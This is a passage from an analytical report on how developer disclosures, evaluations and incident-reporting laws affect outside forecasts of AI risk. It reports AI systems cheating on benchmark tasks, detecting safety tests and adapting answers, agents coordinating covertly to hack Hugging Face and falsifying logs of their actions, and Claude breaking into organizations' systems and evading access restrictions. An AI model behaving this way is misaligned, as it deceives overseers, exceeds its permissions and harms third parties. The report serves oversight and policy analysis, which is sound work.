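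METR's estimates have also become less precise as models have improved. Its test was becoming saturated, meaning that the best models could pass nearly all of it, and few long tasks were left to tell them apart. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. Understanding AI points out that the central estimate was twice that of the previous leader, released two months earlier, but that such a wide interval is weak evidence that progress had sped up. METR also had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January set that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the others. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

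The scoring rule can matter more than the choice of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. If a developer published only one of them without the scoring rule, it could shift an outsider's forecast by a factor of 24.

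METR's latest update added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. According to Faisal, models still do worse than people on work that requires judgment and has no checkable answer. Horizons also differ enormously between fields, as METR (2026) warned in January, so a forecast for software can't simply be applied to laboratory work.

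### Results that only insiders see

A system card contains the results the developer chose to include. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR drafted a summary for the system card, and Anthropic could edit that summary before METR approved the final text.

With that many tests, a developer could mislead outsiders without falsifying anything. Suppose a model's true success rate is 35% on each of twenty dangerous-capability tests, and each test has 40 tasks. By chance, the lowest of the twenty scores will typically be about 14 points too low, so a developer that published only that score would report about 21%. Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose its scores this way, but the possibility is another reason for developers to list every test they run.

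METR's 11-week study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research allows a more detailed comparison of what insiders and outsiders know. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents its main conclusions openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

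METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate on well-defined tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

Outsiders have already built forecasts on this. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who hadn't seen the unredacted version, tried to work out how much more productive Anthropic's researchers must have become. In a simplified version of the argument, computing and better methods each used to supply half of all progress. If progress speeds up by a factor *m* while computing grows as before, methods must be improving 2*m* − 1 times as fast. If finding better methods depends equally on researchers' labor and on computing for experiments,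 labor must have become more productive by the square of that:

$$U = (2m-1)^2$$

| Speed-up in progress | Speed-up in methods | Rise in labor productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4-fold |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2-fold |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8-fold |
| 2.9 | 4.8 | 23-fold |

Cotra settled on roughly tenfold, partly because each new improvement takes more work to find than the last, and called the figure very uncertain. The table assumes that AI caused the whole speed-up, while METR tentatively credits AI with about 80%. To allow for this uncertainty, Cotra widened the estimated speed-up in methods from 2.5–3 to 2–3. A range of 1.4-fold to 23-fold is too wide to show whether AI's effect is modest or transformative. Some of the redacted evidence would presumably narrow it, so this is a clear case of commercial secrecy limiting outsiders' forecasts.

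In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. The confidential report that METR read was less definite, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private data that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

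The difference matters because twofold acceleration is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold in July. By early November, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Someone who relied on the August wording would have had little reason to expect this so soon. An estimate with a range, such as "1.6 to 2.3", would have been a much better warning without revealing anything about Anthropic's methods.

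Even complete results are out of date if they cover only released models. The Rundown AI notes that using a model internally first may give developers a competitive advantage. If horizons double every 3.6 months and a developer's best internal model is three months ahead of the best public model, its horizon is about 1.8 times as long. The proposed disclosures on internal models would reduce outsiders' error even if developers published only a rough comparison with their public models.

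### When a model suspects that it is being tested

Outsiders who forecast misuse or misbehavior must also assume that a model acts in real use much as it did in testing. That assumption is becoming harder to defend for the newest models.

In about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview's behavior, the model privately considered whether it was being tested, according to *Overview*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

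Suspicion weakens prediction because a test reveals little about what a model does when it isn't suspicious. Let *a* be the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test, and let $b_1$ and $b_0$ be its rates of misbehavior with and without suspicion. The testers observe

$$b = a\,b_1 + (1-a)\,b_0$$

but if users' ordinary requests rarely arouse suspicion, outsiders want to know $b_0$. Suppose the observed rate is 3%. If suspicion makes no difference, $b_0$ is also 3%. At the other extreme, all the misbehavior happens when the model suspects nothing. The table shows how high $b_0$ could then be, for the 29% above and for two invented shares:

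| Share of cases with suspicion | Highest $b_0$ consistent with a 3% result |
|---|---|
| 29% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 95% | 60% |

The 60% is a limit rather than an estimate, because a model that considers that it might be in a test may not believe it, and may behave the same way if it does. It might also misbehave more in tests because it concludes that nothing real is at stake. But at 95%, the test result itself can't rule out most of these possibilities.

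Developers could publish separate results for cases where the model's reasoning shows suspicion of a test and cases where it doesn't. This would help if 29% of cases showed suspicion, but much less if 95% did, because only 50 of 1,000 cases would be left without it. Even if the model behaved perfectly in all 50, its true rate of misbehavior could be as high as 6%. Some of those 50 cases might also involve suspicion that the reasoning doesn't mention.

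Models' suspicion that they are being tested would do less harm to forecasts if it stayed constant, because outsiders could compare test results with later behavior over several models and learn how far to adjust. If suspicion changes from one model to the next, an adjustment that worked last year may fail this year. Ability scores are less vulnerable, since a model that tries its best both in tests and in later use will show the same ability, but a model could also deliberately do badly on tests.

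OpenAI acknowledges that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) describes the company's other checks, which include monitoring models during training and internal use and having AI agents search for misbehavior. These should be better evidence than tests of how models ordinarily behave, but they depend on being able to see what a model is doing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which reports that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

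In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned behavior will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It attributed this change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

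## What incident reports can and cannot predict

Incidents show what models have done, including things nobody thought to test for. Outsiders could use past incidents to forecast how often similar ones will happen, but only if they hear about them, and the new laws keep most reports confidential.

### What developers must report, and to whom

California and New York both require reports of a "critical safety incident" and define the term in the same way. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also includes loss of control of a model, or theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), if this causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior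 and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Unless a model has deceived its developer, there is usually nothing to report until someone is injured or killed. If a model has deceived its developer, the developer still has to judge whether the catastrophic risk has materially increased.

| | California | New York (from 2027) | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Critical safety incidents | Same definition | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or violation of fundamental rights |
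| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators |
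| Yearly anonymized summary | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | Not required |

California and New York exempt the reports from public-records requests, according to the text of California's law on the legal site Counsel Stack and the New York State Senate's bill. Officials may share them with other parts of government. Members of the public can also report incidents to California through a confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but the state doesn't have to review these reports.

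Outsiders will have to rely on the yearly summaries. California's first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The law calls for "anonymized and aggregated" information, and a single total might satisfy that. If the total is three, outsiders won't know whether the incidents came from one developer or several. If it is zero, they will learn very little, because much can go wrong without meeting the law's definition of an incident.

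### The warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI hadn't sanctioned, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored.

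California's law may not have covered even this attack. Nothing published suggests that the attack injured anyone or did anything close to $1 billion of damage. The deception clause might apply, because the agents worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests probably wouldn't apply. But OpenAI could argue that the deception didn't materially increase catastrophic risk.

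OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks before the break-in of July 11–13. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed around May 26 that an agent was using a message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission. On June 27, responders traced a security alert to agents in a hacking test, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, they found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI took that system offline and resumed testing on July 7.

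California's law probably didn't require a report on any of these earlier events. If it had covered them, the value of the reports would have depended heavily on the deadline:

| Warning sign | Report due within 72 hours | Report due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | May 29 | June 10 |
| June 27 | June 30 | July 12 |
| July 5 | July 8 | July 20 |

Under New York's deadline, a regulator would have had all three reports before the break-in began, but under California's it would have had only the one from May. This assumes that OpenAI would have recognized the events as reportable. That is doubtful, because OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't see why the agents' communication mattered.

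Outsiders learned about the attack on Hugging Face in stages. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day, sooner than either state's deadline would have required. OpenAI first disclosed the message board at a security conference on August 5, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The number of agents became public on August 26. Until then, people had thought one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

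The ten weeks between the first warning sign and the August conference were the delay that mattered most for forecasting. In June, an outsider estimating the chance that a developer's agents would break into another company during 2026 didn't know that agents were already getting onto the internet and leaving each other messages. Earlier disclosure could have changed that forecast, as well as forecasts of whether agents would cooperate without being told to. The incident surprised even a specialist who investigated it, and who calls it "absolutely wild" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

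The value of these warnings is easy to exaggerate in hindsight. If the May events had led an outsider to raise the estimate from 5% to 20%, their Brier score would have improved from 0.90 to 0.64. But if similar events happen every month and almost never lead to a break-in, 20% would have been too high. To know how much to raise the estimate, outsiders would also need to hear about the warning signs that did not lead to a break-in.

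They also have to take OpenAI's word for most of this early history. METR's investigation concentrated on the week of the attack and did not cover OpenAI's own inquiry or the earlier events in training.

### Whether to make near-miss reports compulsory

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Near misses are useful to forecasters mainly because they are more common than serious incidents. Suppose the frontier developers together have two serious incidents in a year. The underlying yearly rate could plausibly be from 0.24 to 7.2, so a rise to four the next year might easily be chance. If they also have 40 near misses, their underlying rate is probably between 29 and 54, and a rise to 80 near misses would almost certainly mean that the rate had gone up.

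Outsiders would still need to know what fraction of near misses turn into serious incidents. That fraction could rise as models become more capable, or fall as developers get better at containing them.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, wants developers to share near misses voluntarily. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that a broad duty to report would send regulators so many reports that serious problems would be harder to spot. If the definition of a reportable incident were vague, companies would interpret it differently and nobody could compare their figures. The Forum also worries that developers will stop sharing early warnings with each other if doing so exposes them to penalties. Its members agreed in March 2025 to share safety information,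 and the Forum credits the agreement with concrete improvements in safety, though it doesn't describe any.

The argument about vague definitions is good, and accounting history supports it, since companies used the loose definition of a business segment to report as little as they liked. But sharing incident reports only among developers does not help outside forecasters. It may well prevent incidents, which matters more, but legislators would still have to plan without knowing how often agents escape their developers' controls.

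Reports can also be less candid when investigations are voluntary. METR acknowledges that some of its judgment calls were influenced by knowing that its report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in future, though it stands by its conclusions. If the law required investigations, developers couldn't avoid them by not inviting anyone.

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers report near misses to governments, independent experts and other developers that also contribute reports. They point out that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, covers only tangible harm from systems already in use. Under their proposal, some people outside government and industry would see the near-miss reports, but they would need strong information security and might not be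 free to publish what they learned.

Aviation offers a precedent for publishing more. American pilots can confidentially report their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs, with some protection from penalties. Reporting is voluntary, as the Forum would like, but NASA removes names and puts the reports in a public database. Anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI, because readers could often guess which of a handful of developers had written a report.

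A short list of specific reportable events would address much of the Forum's objection. A law could require a report whenever an agent reaches the internet without permission, takes administrator-level control of a system it wasn't supposed to control, or enters another organization's systems. Staff could identify these events without estimating catastrophic risk, and at least two of OpenAI's three warning signs would have qualified. Regulators could then publish quarterly counts of each type of event.

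### Why counts need a measure of use

Suppose developers report 10 incidents one year and 40 the next, while the number of hours that agents work grows tenfold. The count has quadrupled, but the rate per hour has fallen by 60%:

$$\frac{40/10}{10} = 0.4$$

The count is useful for judging total harm, and the rate for deciding whether to let an agent use your computer. Knowing both helps in forecasting next year's count. If all the trends continue, extending the count alone gives a forecast of 160 incidents, and so does extending agent-hours and the rate separately. But if agent-hours only double next year and the rate falls by another 60%, there will be 32 incidents, and the forecast of an outsider who had only the counts will be five times too high.

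No state law requires developers to report agent-hours. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, which is a rough substitute because capacity can sit idle. If incidents rose fourfold over the same year, incidents per unit of capacity would have fallen by about 13%.

The choice of denominator can also make the same behavior look common or very rare. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organizations' systems during hacking tests, after a misconfiguration connected the supposedly simulated tests to the real internet. It later found a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the searches that found these cases. In a separate hacking test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people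 and organizations in nine of the 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Denominator | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 43 runs of the UK hacking test | 9 | 1 in 5 |
| About 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests that might have had internet access | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| 9.2 million transcripts flagged for signs of internet access | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
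| About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

All of these rates are accurate, but they measure different things, and a developer that wanted to look safe could publish only the lowest one. The UK figure is the most relevant to a capable model with internet access and no cyber safeguards, though with only 43 runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The lowest rate is nearly useless for predicting how such a model would behave, because Claude probably had no opportunity to break into anything in most of the 481 million transcripts.

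Rates measured in tests also don't directly predict rates in ordinary use. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of hacking test, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Incident reports should therefore state whether safeguards were on, and developers should report hours of use separately for testing, internal work and customers.

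### Crash reports from automated vehicles

The closest working system is run by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. Since 2021, it has required companies to report crashes involving driverless cars and cars with advanced driver assistance. For each crash, NHTSA publishes the company's name, the date, the location and the severity of any injuries. This is far more than the public will learn about incidents under the state AI laws.

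Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the car was in conditions its system was designed for. Tesla has often done so. Outsiders can still count Tesla's crashes, but they struggle to work out what went wrong or whether a software update helped.

The order doesn't make companies report mileage, so outsiders can't use the reports to compare crash rates. In NHTSA's first release of data, in 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 reported crashes involving driver assistance. That didn't establish that its system was the most dangerous, because nobody outside the companies knew how far each company's cars had driven with the system switched on. Tesla's cars also send crash data to the company automatically, while some other manufacturers hear about a crash only if a customer complains, so Tesla probably reported a larger share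 of its crashes than they did.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, voluntarily publishes its mileage, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate. In 2025, Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Waymo has an interest in that result, but outsiders can check much of the calculation against the public crash reports. They can also dispute the comparison with human drivers, who often don't report minor crashes to the police.

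The count also depends on NHTSA's reporting rules. In June 2025 the agency stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes, so a drop since then could reflect the new rule rather than safer cars. A regulator that changes its definition of an AI incident should publish at least one year's figures under both definitions, much as companies had to restate their earlier results under SFAS 131.

An AI equivalent of Waymo's mileage would be harder to define because hours of agent use vary more in risk than miles of driving. An hour in which an agent tidies a spreadsheet carries much less risk than an hour in which it tests network security. Hours with internet access, or with permission to change other systems, would probably be better measures than total hours.

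### Incidents that nobody noticed

Reporting deadlines begin when a developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe one occurred, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report. Anthropic started reviewing its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the earliest case it found dated from April, according to a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman. The case Anthropic found in August dated from January, and the first search had missed it.

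Two of the three victim organizations in the July disclosure hadn't detected Claude's activity before Anthropic contacted them, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

Incident reports can increase while actual incidents decrease if developers get better at detecting them. Suppose the true number of incidents falls from 40 to 30, while the share that developers detect rises from 25% to 60%. Reports would rise from 10 to 18. An outsider looking only at announcement dates would have seen a sudden burst of AI break-ins in July 2026, partly because one company's disclosure prompted another to search its records.

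Outsiders could partly correct for this if each report gave the date of the incident, the date of its discovery and the number of transcripts searched. With a few years of such data, they could estimate how many of the latest year's incidents were still undiscovered. Developers could also plant fake incidents in their records and publish the share their monitoring caught, which would measure detection directly.

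### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious events that the company disclosed on October 9. In these cases, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or got around restrictions on data or on its own web access. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal. It withheld the organizations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

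*Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) describes one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic hadn't disclosed this or the other episodes before its October report.

Earlier disclosure probably wouldn't have changed forecasts of catastrophe, because outsiders already knew by August about much more serious break-ins. It could have improved forecasts of how often agents overstep their instructions on ordinary websites. Those events seem common enough for researchers to score such forecasts within a year, so they are a good way to test whether incident reports improve forecasts at all.

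Such a test would need a fixed definition of "incident", because a forecast of ten incidents next year could be right under one definition and badly wrong under another. Under California's law, Anthropic may have had no critical safety incidents in 2026. Counting unauthorized access during misconfigured hacking tests gives four, and including the UK tests and the October cases gives more. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, monitors AI incidents in the news. Its page *Anthropic's Claude Source Code Leak Reveals Ambitious AI Agent Capabilities* (2026) classifies the leak as a "hazard" rather than an incident because, according to the page's AI-generated explanation, no harm had yet occurred.

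Disclosed incidents also tend to lead to fixes, so past rates are a poor guide to future ones. Anthropic has restricted some kinds of internet access during testing, and the UK institute no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests. An outsider who projected the 2026 rate forward without knowing about these changes would probably predict too many incidents of the same kind.
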